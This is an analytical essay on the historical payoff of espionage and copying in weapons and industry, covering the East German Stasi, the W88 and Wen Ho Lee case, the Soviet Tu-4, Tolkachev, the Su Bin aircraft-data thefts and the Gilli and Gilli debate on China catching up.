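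Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very limited staff and equipment. Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now find the same resources. His examples leave some doubt about this, since they include Italy and Sweden, which had advanced industries and good universities. Their success is weak evidence of what Libya could have done. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research program, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own institutions. He and Braut-Hegghammer largely agree on this.

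Kemp's argument also does not directly refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, because they were writing about weapon design and he is writing about fissile material. But it does affect how much Khan's theft mattered. If a country with Pakistan's resources could have developed a simple centrifuge by itself, the theft brought the Pakistani bomb forward by some years rather than making it possible. Nobody can say how many years, and in 1975 Pakistan was at the very start of the period when Kemp thinks the barrier came down.

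The history of the centrifuge gives another reason to doubt that tacit knowledge was always the obstacle. Ord, drawing on Kemp's research, notes that centrifuges finally became practical through fairly small changes that used existing engineering techniques. Wartime teams in the United States and the Soviet Union had missed these changes because they settled on a basic design too early. An engineer could have described the changes in a few sentences, and a competent rival could have acted on them.

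### What East Germany gained from industrial spying

Weapons programs are too few and too different for anyone to estimate the average return on stealing technology. East Germany offers a much larger sample, though it covers ordinary industries rather than weapons. The Stasi, its secret police and intelligence service, kept a database of the material its informants sent from the West. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to estimate what the country gained from spying between 1970 and 1989.

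The two economists measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital. In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) matched the flow of stolen information in each sector with the productivity gap between West and East Germany in that sector. If spying helped, the gap should have narrowed more in sectors that received more information. A chart from the study, published by the American Economic Association, compares East German computer production with the number of intelligence reports on the subject.

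They found that spying narrowed the gap. Without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Earlier versions of the paper put the effect at around 10 percent. But East Germany remained far behind. ITIF (2020), an American technology policy institute, reports from the 2017 version that West German productivity was 3.6 times as high as East Germany's. If that figure is right, the published estimate implies that it would have been about 4.2 times as high without spying.

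The method can't fully separate spying from other reasons some industries improved faster. The Stasi may have sent its informants after technology for industries that the government was already favoring with money and staff, which would make the spying look more productive than it was. A working-paper version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* reports that the result held up when Glitz and Meyersson allowed for several other ways technology could have reached East Germany. This makes the finding more credible but does not remove the problem of favored industries.

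Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and the effect was larger in sectors that were already closer to the West German level. Both results fit the idea of absorptive capacity. An industry with good engineers could use a valuable report, while a less advanced one might have needed it more but been less able to act on it.

The 2017 version also estimated that espionage costing €11 million had returned €5.8 billion, a ratio of more than 500 to one. The €11 million is probably too small to include the wages of the engineers and factory workers who turned reports into products. The return depended on their work, so the ratio is a poor guide to what another government would gain by hiring more spies.

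Analysts disagree somewhat about whether relying on theft weakens a country's own research. The New Zealand Initiative's *The economics of cheating* compares East Germany to a student who copies answers and never learns the subject. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) describes espionage as a cheaper but riskier way to innovate for countries that struggle to pay for research, and says it yields fewer breakthroughs. The productivity estimate compares East Germany with a hypothetical East Germany that did not spy, so it does not measure how the country would have done if it had spent two decades building up its own research instead.

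The history of East German microelectronics suggests that dependence on theft could be hard to end. The government made the industry a national priority and relied heavily on Western designs and smuggled equipment. In September 1988, East German engineers presented Erich Honecker, the country's leader, with a sample of a one-megabit memory chip. Japanese companies were already selling such chips in large numbers, and East Germany never managed to mass-produce its own. By the time its engineers had learned to copy one generation of chips, Western and Japanese companies were moving on to the next, so the Stasi had to keep stealing to stop the gap from growing.

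## The alleged Chinese theft of American warhead designs

China had the scientists and industry that Libya lacked, so it could have made good use of a stolen warhead design. It could also have designed an advanced warhead on its own, which makes theft hard to prove. In the 1990s American officials suspected that Chinese spies had obtained secrets of the W88, the most advanced nuclear warhead on American submarine missiles. None of the four reviews of the matter in 1999 traced a deployed Chinese weapon to an American design, and prosecutors never charged their main suspect with spying.

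### The Chinese tests and the 1995 document

China's warheads of the late 1970s were roughly equal to American ones of the 1950s, according to *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*, a chapter of the 1999 report by a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox. Only large missiles and aircraft could carry the Chinese warheads. China kept its long-range missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy could target. Mobile missiles would be safer but would need smaller warheads. From 1992 to 1996 China held a series of nuclear tests, apparently to finish developing such warheads before it signed the treaty banning tests.

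The tests led American officials to argue over whether China was using stolen designs. In 1995 the Energy Department, which owned the weapons laboratories, assembled a panel of scientists to study the question. The panel found only a "limited compromise" of classified information, according to the Attorney General's Review Team, a later Justice Department inquiry led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows.

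That same year, someone approached the CIA outside China and handed over a Chinese document marked secret. It contained design information on the W88 and technical details of other American warheads, five by the Cox Committee's count and six by a White House panel's. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, but the reviews of 1999 could not explain why China would reveal what it knew. Even so, American analysts could compare the document with the real warheads, and they concluded that it contained American design information.

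Energy Department investigators were also looking for a source, and compared the people who had worked on the W88 with those who had traveled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. One person in both groups was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen at Los Alamos. He worked in X Division, which handled hydrogen bomb designs and computer codes, and the FBI had already investigated him in the early 1980s. In May 1996 the department sent a report calling Lee and his wife, Sylvia, "the most logical suspects" to the FBI, which opened a full investigation.

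The information could have come from many other places. In *Assessments*, part of a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel led by former senator Warren Rudman found that numerous government and military organizations had held key W88 data since at least 1983, and that private contractors also had such information. Yet the government opened only one investigation, which covered one warhead, a four-year period and the bomb designers at the laboratories.

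### What the four reviews concluded

Congress set up the Cox Committee in June 1998 to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The investigation expanded to the weapons laboratories in October, which left less than three months for the nuclear part. The committee's Republicans and Democrats approved the classified report unanimously on 30 December, and a public version followed on 25 May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*.

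Intelligence officers and weapon designers from the laboratories wrote the damage assessment that the Cox Committee had asked for, and outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah then reviewed it (CIA, *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment*, 1999). President Bill Clinton asked the Rudman panel to study security at the laboratories. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) wrote the fourth review, *The Cox Committee Report*, an unofficial critique for Stanford University that Michael May edited.

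| Review | What China had obtained | How sure it was | Stolen designs in deployed Chinese weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox Committee, May 1999 | Classified information on seven warheads, including the W88, and on the neutron bomb | Certain of the thefts; judged that they had saved China years | None reported; expected in the next generation |
| Intelligence damage assessment, April 1999 | At least basic design information on several modern warheads, including the W88 | Certain of espionage, which had "probably" sped up Chinese work; unable to tell how much China got | None; no new weapons deployed so far |
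| Rudman panel, June 1999 | Agreed with the damage assessment | Thought very damaging losses "may have occurred"; had no authority to rule on espionage | No separate finding |
| Stanford critique, December 1999 | Possibly some classified information on the W88 | Found the public evidence too thin to judge | None; nothing tied any Chinese weapon to American secrets |

The Cox Committee and the American intelligence agencies agreed that China had spied successfully but differed on what it had gained. The committee wrote that China "may have acquired" detailed documents and blueprints. The agencies did not know whether China had any, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. They thought China had more likely used American information to guide its own designers than to reproduce American warheads. An official who briefed Congress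 told the Los Angeles Times (1999), "We can't determine how much they got".

The committee argued that the thefts had saved China years of work, mainly on the grounds that China had held too few tests to develop modern warheads alone. China had carried out 45 tests by 1996, compared with 210 by France, 715 by the Soviet Union and about 1,030 by the United States. These totals are a poor measure of what one small warhead requires. The United States developed far more types of weapon than China, and many of its tests served other purposes. China also started later and knew that small warheads were possible. The committee conceded that it was hard to say how much the thefts had sped up Chinese work, because nobody outside China knew how good Chinese designers were.

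Some members of the Cox Committee thought the public report went too far. In the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, complained that because of haste the report still contained statements that would not stand up to scrutiny. He objected most to sweeping claims about stolen designs. He also pointed out that the United States had deployed three kinds of neutron bomb, a weapon meant to kill mainly by radiation, though the committee had said it never deployed one.

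Wolfgang Panofsky, the Stanford physicist who wrote the critique's nuclear chapter, thought it extremely improbable that any country could copy a warhead from partial information without drawings. China might instead have borrowed some general principles to improve a design of its own. It had tested a device that possibly used principles similar to the W88's, but American experts believed the device was larger and "not even remotely a copy". Panofsky also doubted that China would put a new warhead on its missiles without testing it first, though this objection would not apply to a warhead tested before 1996.

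Like the Cox Committee, the Stanford group had a stake in the dispute. May had directed Livermore, one of the laboratories under criticism, and another contributor still worked there. The group also had to rely on public evidence, and questioned whether the 1995 document contained anything not already in print. The Rudman panel had read the document and found that it "unquestionably" contained highly sensitive information, so its judgment on this point is more reliable. The panel rejected both extreme views in the press, that China had learned very little and that it had nearly duplicated the W88.

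The reviews disagreed less about the immediate danger. The Cox Committee accepted that the thefts had not yet changed the strategic balance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, Clinton similarly said in April 1999 that China had at best "only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in fifteen years. The committee worried that smaller warheads would let China deploy mobile missiles that were hard to find. Panofsky replied that such missiles could make a crisis safer, since China would have less reason to fear losing them in a first strike.

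### Why outsiders could not settle it

The 1995 document was good evidence that China had some American secrets, but it did not show whether Chinese designers had used them. To find out, an outsider would have needed to know how the Chinese warheads were built. Fallout had given clues about the design of early Soviet bombs, but China tested underground in the 1990s, and most of the debris stayed there.

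Most of the evidence was also secret. The Cox Committee repeatedly noted that the Clinton administration had forbidden it to publish more about particular thefts, and the intelligence agencies released only the main findings of their assessment, so readers who doubted either account could not check it. The administration had plausible reasons for the secrecy, since it was still investigating some cases and needed to protect its sources. But it was also under attack for reacting slowly, which gave its critics a reason to distrust its decisions about what to withhold.

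Even with all the files, the intelligence agencies could not separate what China learned by spying from what it learned from scientific conferences, published papers, declassified documents, press leaks and its own research. A leak in conversation also leaves no missing document for investigators to find. The Cox Committee described an American scientist whose hosts pressed him to solve a weapons problem while he was lecturing in China. He knew the answer was classified, so he offered an analogy. He saw at once that they had understood the hint and that he had revealed too much.

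China had shown its own skill by building a hydrogen bomb quickly, which made it even harder to tell whether it had copied American designs. Any designer fitting a powerful warhead into a narrow cone faces the same physics, so two teams could arrive at similar shapes independently. The best proof of copying would be an arbitrary detail or a mistake that a second team had no reason to repeat, but finding one would require examining a Chinese warhead or its drawings. Even the drawings might not reveal copying if China had borrowed ideas rather than parts, as the intelligence agencies thought likely.

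### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The FBI gave the Lee case little attention for most of three years. Its Albuquerque office ranked the case among its lowest priorities and gave other work to two agents whom headquarters had sent to help. The FBI also wanted Lee to keep his access to secrets so that he would not suspect anything. In August 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh told the Energy Department that the investigation was no longer a reason to leave Lee in place. The department did not move him out of X Division until December 1998. Throughout that time he could enter a vault of 50,000 classified documents, and the FBI was not monitoring him.

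In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported that China had exploited leaks from Los Alamos and referred to an unnamed Chinese-American scientist. The laboratory fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee, two days later, according to Democracy Now!'s *Wen Ho Lee–New York Times Apologizes*. FBI agents also interrogated him and made threatening references to electrocution. The newspaper later published a note acknowledging its part in the affair.

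Lee had agreed to a search of his office, which unexpectedly led investigators to discover that he had copied secret weapon codes from the laboratory's protected computers to an open network and then onto portable tapes. These codes are programs that calculate how nuclear weapons behave. Prosecutors charged him with 59 felonies for mishandling the material, but not with spying, and he denied giving anything to China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement awaiting trial, according to Fox News' *Justice Department Releases Report on Wen Ho Lee Probe*.

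On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified data, and Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served. ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reports that Parker apologized to Lee for the "unfair" way the government had held him in custody and said of the officials responsible, "They have embarrassed our entire nation." But Parker also told Lee that he had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment, according to a transcript in The New York Times' *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000).

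Clinton called the case "quite troubling" and criticized both departments, but Attorney General Janet Reno did not apologize, according to Salon's *No apologies* (2000). She said prosecutors had always wanted Lee to explain what he had done with the tapes, and that the plea agreement now required him to.

Assessments differ on how much the codes could have helped China. The Justice Department's reviewers called the contents of X Division's computers the "crown jewels" of the American arsenal. The Cox Committee thought such codes would be especially useful to a country that had conducted few nuclear tests and could conduct no more. Panofsky doubted that the codes would have helped much, because they were incomplete and suited to the people who had written them.

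#### What the Justice Department review found

Bellows and his team finished their review in May 2000. They concluded that the FBI's investigation had been flawed in almost every important respect, and that the Energy Department had misled the FBI from the start about what its scientists had found. As a result, the government had spent "years investigating the wrong crime" (review quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2001).

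The FBI had missed an earlier chance to catch Lee copying the files. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report* (2000) describes a preliminary inquiry into Lee that the FBI approved in April 1994, while he was moving secret files to the open network. The agent in charge did almost no work on the case for more than a year. When the Energy Department reported its suspicions about the W88 in 1995, the FBI suspended this inquiry instead of expanding it. A search of Lee's computer could have exposed the copying five years earlier.

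In August 1997 the Justice Department refused to ask a court for permission to put Lee under secret surveillance. Bellows's team thought this was wrong, because the FBI's draft application met the legal standard. But the draft repeated the Energy Department's false statements, so no official who knew the facts could properly have submitted it.

Wen Ho Lee's detention looks especially harsh when compared with the punishment of Peter Lee, another Taiwanese-born scientist. Wen Ho Lee was never charged with telling China anything, but he spent far longer in a cell. In December 1997 Peter Lee pleaded guilty to having given Chinese weapons scientists classified information in 1985 about how to use lasers to create tiny fusion explosions, which help researchers study nuclear weapons without testing them. He also admitted to a classified disclosure about detecting submarines, but prosecutors did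 not charge him with it because the Defense Department did not want the subject discussed in court. He received a year in a halfway house, a $20,000 fine and 3,000 hours of community service.

### The laboratories and their Chinese-American staff

The Rudman panel wrote that the Energy Department had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever seen. Classified papers on the most advanced weapons had once turned up on public library shelves at Los Alamos. Presidents and energy secretaries had tried to reform the department, but its staff had outlasted them. In PFIAB (1999), the panel concluded that the department could not reform itself and proposed putting the weapons laboratories under a largely or fully independent agency. Later that year, Congress created such an agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, inside the department.

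The Energy Department also introduced lie detector tests for employees with access to sensitive information and tightened its computer rules. In September 2000, after computer drives with nuclear secrets had temporarily gone missing at Los Alamos, two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, reviewed security there. They found that frequent, inconsistent and politically driven security changes had left staff unsure who was responsible for what, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP 2000). They also warned that protecting existing secrets was not enough if the laboratories stopped producing new ones.

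Suspicion fell heavily on scientists of Chinese descent. The Cox Committee claimed that China sometimes used ethnic ties to recruit laboratory employees. The Stanford group objected that the committee's report treated nearly every Chinese visitor as a potential spy, and so cast doubt on Asian-born staff throughout American industry. *Government Owes Wen Ho Lee an Apology*, a Los Angeles Times column, said the affair had called into question the loyalty of every government scientist with a Chinese surname.

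Bellows's team rejected the charge that investigators had chosen the Lees because of their race, but the investigators' method could still have affected Chinese-American staff most, because they were more likely than most to have family or professional contacts in China. The method also could not detect a spy who avoided such contacts, and it did not apply to the many people outside the laboratories who had held W88 data.

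Contact between the two countries' weapons scientists also declined. Since the mid-1990s, a small American program had worked with Chinese laboratories on protecting nuclear materials and verifying arms control treaties. The Stanford group found no evidence that this program had leaked weapon secrets. After the first news of the Cox Committee's findings in early 1999, China postponed visits and canceled activities, and the United States lost some of its few opportunities to learn about China's weapons program from the people who ran it.

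### Former Los Alamos scientists in China

China can also gain American knowledge by hiring people who have it. In *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), the American company Strider Technologies counted at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and Chinese government talent programs had recruited thirteen of those. Strider linked some of the returning scientists to work on hypersonic missiles, drones, quieter submarines and warheads that penetrate deep underground.

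Strider sells this kind of research to companies and governments, so it benefits when they take the threat seriously. Its count is also a poor measure of lost secrets. Los Alamos does much unclassified research, and more than nine in ten of the scientists on the list had never been permanent employees. Those who moved could legally use their general training and experience in a new job, as long as they passed on nothing classified.

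Recruitment may be just as useful to China as theft, and it is harder to prevent. Treating Chinese-born scientists as suspects can encourage them to leave, and the United States had already lost Qian Xuesen to China's missile program that way.

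## Stolen aircraft data, from the B-29 to the F-35

Nobody outside China could examine the warheads that Chinese designers may have built from copied designs. Aircraft are easier to judge, because outsiders can photograph them, note when they first fly and sometimes watch them fight. Copying in aviation also goes back to the 1940s, when Soviet engineers took an American B-29 bomber apart and produced more than 800 copies.

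### The Soviet copy of the B-29

The B-29 was the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War. Stalin asked three times for B-29s under the American aid program, and the United States refused. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft.

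According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, Stalin ordered an exact copy of the B-29 in June 1945 and canceled a bomber that Andrei Tupolev was already designing. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second for reference and gave the third to test pilots. A thousand draftsmen made 40,000 drawings of some 105,000 parts, and more than 900 factories and institutes worked on the copy. Called the Tu-4, it first flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order, and became fully operational in 1948 and 1949.

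Copying the B-29 was reverse engineering rather than espionage, although Soviet intelligence had already collected some of the plane's manuals and photographs. It shows close to the most a copyist can gain from a foreign design. Tupolev had complete aircraft to measure, fly and compare with the copy, and an industry that had just built tens of thousands of warplanes. Soviet factories had also built American Wright engines under license, so they could use a related engine instead of copying the B-29's.

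Even so, Tupolev could not copy the B-29 exactly. American aluminum sheet came in thicknesses set in fractions of an inch, which Soviet mills could not match, so he varied the thickness of the skin. He also used Soviet cannon, and he bought tires abroad because Soviet factories could not make them large enough. His team did copy the computerized system for aiming the guns, which surprised Western observers.

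Copying was also expensive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the Soviet Union spent more on the Tu-4 than on any earlier aviation project, just as the United States had with the B-29. Nobody knows how much time copying saved, because Stalin canceled Tupolev's own design, which Tupolev thought could have carried more and flown farther than the B-29.

The Tu-4 was soon out of date. In the Korean War, Soviet-built jet fighters shot down American B-29s, and Soviet commanders realized their own version was just as vulnerable. They had begun dismantling the fleet by 1954. Copying the B-29 had still given the Soviet Union a bomber that could drop an atomic bomb and taught its factories new materials and methods.

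### Tolkachev and the use of stolen data to defeat a weapon

A state can also use stolen data to learn how to counter a weapon it does not want to build. The United States did this with documents from Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow institute that designed radars for Soviet combat aircraft.

Tolkachev first approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a gas station in January 1977. The CIA suspected a Soviet trap and ignored him for more than a year, according to *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003). From 1979 Tolkachev met CIA officers more than 20 times. He took secret papers home at lunchtime, photographed them while his family was out, and handed over hundreds of rolls of film. The papers covered fighter radars, weapon-aiming systems, surface-to-air missiles and tests of how well Soviet radars resisted jamming. Much of this equipment was not yet in service.

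American military officials said in May 1979 that Tolkachev's material had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". That December, the Defense Department reported that the Air Force had completely changed its plans for an expensive electronics package on one of its newest fighters. A CIA historian's review of David Hoffman's book about the case, *The Billion Dollar Spy* (Dujmovic 2016), cites an Air Force estimate that Tolkachev saved about $2 billion in research and development.

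All of these figures come from the people who received the material, and none of them has published a calculation. The CIA also had a reason to advertise a success. But the Air Force changed a specific plan because of the documents, and that is better evidence than the totals. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that Tolkachev was part of a Soviet deception. Dujmovic rejects this, and Royden notes that the first material agreed with what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted signals. The Soviet Union also executed Tolkachev in 1986, after two CIA officers, Edward Lee Howard and Aldrich Ames, betrayed him.

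Hoffman sees some of Tolkachev's influence in the air war over Iraq in 1991, when U.S. Air Force fighters shot down 39 aircraft, by his count, without losing any to Iraqi fighters. That is weak evidence of the documents' value, because the Americans also had better-trained pilots, radar aircraft to direct them and far more planes.

Defeating a radar takes much less knowledge than building one. An engineer designing a jammer needs to know which signals the radar uses and how it responds to interference, but not how a factory makes its parts, so much of the tacit knowledge that a copyist would lack is irrelevant. The information also stays useful for as long as the enemy keeps the equipment. In 1980 a CIA memorandum estimated that Tolkachev's material would stay valuable for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviets discovered his spying, because they would need that long to design and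 deploy replacements. The task force studying his documents was still using them in about 1990.

### The F-35, F-22 and C-17 thefts

From October 2008 to March 2014, Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, helped Chinese air force officers steal data about American military aircraft. These included the C-17, a large transport, and the F-22 and F-35, stealth fighters shaped and coated to be hard to detect by radar. Su told the officers which companies to target. After they broke in, they emailed him lists of files, and he chose which to take.

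Canadian police arrested Su in July 2014, and he pleaded guilty in Los Angeles in March 2016. He faced up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems*. In July 2016 he received 46 months. The department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* names Boeing as one victim and describes the stolen data as covering the C-17 and "certain fighter jets". The FBI's complaint named the F-22 and F-35.

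The Register (2016) repeats the best-known figure in the case, 630,000 files on the C-17 totaling 65 gigabytes. The figure comes from the hackers' own report, which the FBI found among their emails. They had reason to make the theft sound impressive, because they were reporting their results to superiors and Su hoped to sell the data. If the figures are right, the average file was only about 100 kilobytes, which is small for a detailed computer model of an aircraft part.

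Claims about the F-35 are larger and vaguer. In April 2009 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed current and former officials, reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, said it knew of no loss of classified information. In January 2015 *Der Spiegel* published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. In them, the agency blamed China for stealing terabytes of F-35 data. In 2017 an Australian official disclosed that hackers had taken about 30 gigabytes of data from a small local contractor, including some unclassified F-35 material, but did not say who was responsible.

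| Aircraft | Amount claimed | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| C-17 | 630,000 files, 65 gigabytes | The hackers' own report |
| F-35 | Several terabytes | Unnamed officials, 2009 |
| F-35 | Terabytes | Leaked National Security Agency documents, 2015 |
| F-35 and other systems | About 30 gigabytes | Australian official, 2017 |

These amounts are a poor guide to what a thief could do with the data. A terabyte of test recordings or duplicate files could be less useful than a few pages describing a coating. According to the leaked documents, the stolen data included the number and type of modules in the F-35's radar, methods of cooling the engine's exhaust and maps of heat at the rear of the aircraft. Engineers designing a heat-seeking missile could use such a map without being able to build any part of an F-35. China may therefore have found the data more useful for designing air defenses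 than aircraft, though no public evidence shows how it used the data.

The C-17 data probably reached China too late to determine the basic design of its large transport, the Y-20. The Chinese government had approved the project by 2007, a year before the conspiracy began. The Y-20 first flew in January 2013 and entered service in 2016. The stolen files could still have helped Chinese engineers solve particular problems or check their own results, but they did not give China an engine for the plane, and the first Y-20s used Russian ones.

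### Attempts to get jet engines

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, tried to recruit an engineer at the American manufacturer GE Aviation to learn how it made engine fan blades from composite materials, which are lighter than metal. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited the engineer to give a talk, and Xu met him under a false name. The FBI learned of the visit and persuaded the engineer to cooperate. When Xu traveled to Belgium in April 2018, expecting to copy files from the engineer's laptop, Belgian police arrested him.

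A jury in Ohio convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiracy and attempted theft of trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. The sentence was five times as long as Su's, although Su's group had taken the data it wanted. The United States released Xu in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

Others tried to buy whole engines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Woman Sentenced to 50 Months in Prison* reports the case of Wenxia Man, who conspired to export a drone, technical data and fighter engines, including those of the F-22 and F-35, to China. With an engine, Chinese engineers could have measured parts and tested materials, as Tupolev's team had done with the B-29, but they would still have had to work out how to make the turbine blades.

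### Gilli and Gilli's case that copying has become harder

Political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli doubt that this kind of theft can close the gap between China and the United States. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), they argue that copying a weapon is worthwhile only if the imitator can build up the necessary skills and facilities fairly easily and the original producer's knowledge spreads before the weapon becomes obsolete. They argue that both conditions held around 1900, but that weapons have since become too complex.

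More can go wrong in a modern combat aircraft than in older ones. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 carried about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 carries 5.6 million. Every component has to work with the others, and small errors matter much more than they used to. On one American stealth aircraft, three screws that stood less than an eighth of an inch above the surface ruined its concealment from radar.

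Civilian industry also helps less than it once did. Car makers could switch to building aircraft engines during the First World War, but no ordinary business needs stealth coatings or the machine tools for a modern fighter engine. Gilli and Gilli give the example of quiet American submarine propellers. The Soviet Union learned how they were made from a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

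Finally, knowledge of how to build these weapons is now spread across large organizations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, whereas more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Klaus Fuchs could describe most of the plutonium bomb, but a spy among the F-35's engineers would know only a small part of the aircraft. Even the original producer can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more of a secret warhead material it had made in the 1980s, few records or experienced staff remained, and making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

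#### Germany and the *Dreadnought*

Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing China with Germany before the First World War. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had been building modern battleships for little more than a decade, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval program, had discouraged research on the turbines and long-range guns it now needed. Even so, Germany produced comparable ships within three to five years. Its ships had better armor than Britain's, and by Gilli and Gilli's count, the two fleets hit their targets at similar rates at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

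In 2019 Gilli and Gilli judged that China's stealth fighters were still inferior after twenty years of work. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they added that China was also behind in jet engines and aerospace software. Copying the F-22 should have been an easier task for China, because its economy was growing much faster than Germany's had, it could buy foreign technology, and it spied on a far larger scale.

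### Objections to the argument

Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated Gilli and Gilli's thesis in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Michael Horowitz was an obvious critic because Gilli and Gilli had quoted his earlier view that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy. He argues in his own work that reorganizing armed forces to use a new weapon is often harder than copying it. He had also warned that closer ties between military and civilian industry could make weapons technology easier to steal. If he is right, the F-22 is a poor guide to drones and other weapons made largely from commercial parts. Robert Farley, another specialist in military technology, also discussed the article, and Gilli and Gilli replied to him in The Diplomat about which historical cases resemble China's rise.

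The *Dreadnought* is an imperfect example of copying. The idea of a battleship with only big guns was circulating by 1903, and the United States was designing one before the British ship was finished. Some of Germany's quick success came from strengths it already had, such as the Krupp steelworks, which made some of the best armor and guns in the world.

The Tu-4 also shows that a country can copy an aircraft with a large number of parts. The B-29 had more than 100,000 by the Soviet count, and the Soviet Union reproduced it in two years. This suggests that precision and hidden knowledge are bigger obstacles than the number of parts. It does not refute Gilli and Gilli, since Tupolev had the aircraft itself and needed no software.

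A state can sometimes buy what it cannot make. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought the accurate milling machines it lacked for submarine propellers from Japan's Toshiba Machine, with controls from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, in breach of Western export rules. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to improve before the machines arrived. The propeller case is therefore stronger evidence that lacking the right tools delays copying than that it prevents it.

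*Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from MITRE, an American research organization that advises the government, takes a position between the two sides. It attributes most of the Chinese armed forces' current capabilities to the absorption of foreign technology, but agrees that advanced systems are difficult to copy. These findings are compatible, because a country can modernize its forces by copying older or simpler equipment and still struggle to copy the newest fighter.

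### Chinese fighters and engines since 2019

China has made more progress since 2019 than Gilli and Gilli's article would suggest. Outside estimates in 2025 put its fleet of J-20 stealth fighters at around 300, compared with 187 production F-22s. China showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and in September 2025 released video of the naval J-35 taking off from an aircraft carrier. The United States still had far more experience with stealth aircraft, and more than 1,200 F-35s had been built by then.

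The J-35 resembles the F-35 but has two engines instead of one, so it cannot be a direct copy. The resemblance may come partly from stolen data and partly from the physics of hiding an aircraft from radar. The J-20 looks much less like either American fighter. It first flew in January 2011, less than two years after the first public reports of the F-35 thefts, so those thefts could hardly have supplied its basic design. In December 2024 China flew two new tailless combat aircraft with no obvious American original in service.

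Engines remained a weakness for longer. Early J-20s used Russian engines, which Chinese WS-10s replaced around 2020. A more powerful engine, the WS-15, had reached flight tests by 2023, and some analysts think China has since begun fitting it to new aircraft. ISIC's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) describes Chinese institutes developing blisks, which reduce weight by combining an engine's blades and the disk that holds them in a single piece, and reports one success with a titanium blisk made by laser. Making one good part is much easier than producing engines that last for thousands of hours, and China publishes little about how long its engines last. At the end of 2025, seven years after Xu's arrest, China's C919 airliner still depended on engines from a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran.

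These developments weaken the claim that China cannot catch up soon, but much of the explanation still holds. China needed decades of investment, trained engineers and its own test aircraft, as Gilli and Gilli would predict. It is harder to tell whether the J-20 matches the F-22. Neither Chinese stealth fighter had a known combat record by the end of 2025, and the most important measurements, such as how each appears on radar, are secret.

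#### A lag of twelve years

The US Air Force declared the F-22 ready for combat in December 2005, and China's defense ministry announced that the J-20 was in service in September 2017, a lag of 11 years and 9 months. That is longer than in the earlier cases, but modern aircraft also take their original designers much longer to develop. The table counts development time from the start of design for the *Dreadnought* and B-29, and from the 1986 prototype contracts for the F-22.

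| Original, with year of service | Copy or rival, with year of service | Time to develop the original | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | Germany's *Nassau*, 1909 | About 2 years | About 3 years |
| B-29, 1944 | Tu-4, 1948 to 1949 | About 4 years | 4 to 5 years |
| F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | About 19 years | About 12 years |

Germany and the Soviet Union took at least as long to follow a rival's weapon as the rival had taken to develop it. China took about two-thirds as long. By this rough measure, following has not become slower relative to inventing, although China could start before the F-22 entered service and did not have to match it.

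The 12-year lag does not measure how much time spying saved. Comparing the dates also assumes that the two aircraft are equivalent. Entering service means different things in the two air forces, and an early J-20 with Russian engines was not the aircraft its designers had planned. Part of the lag may be due to when China decided to start and how much it was willing to spend.

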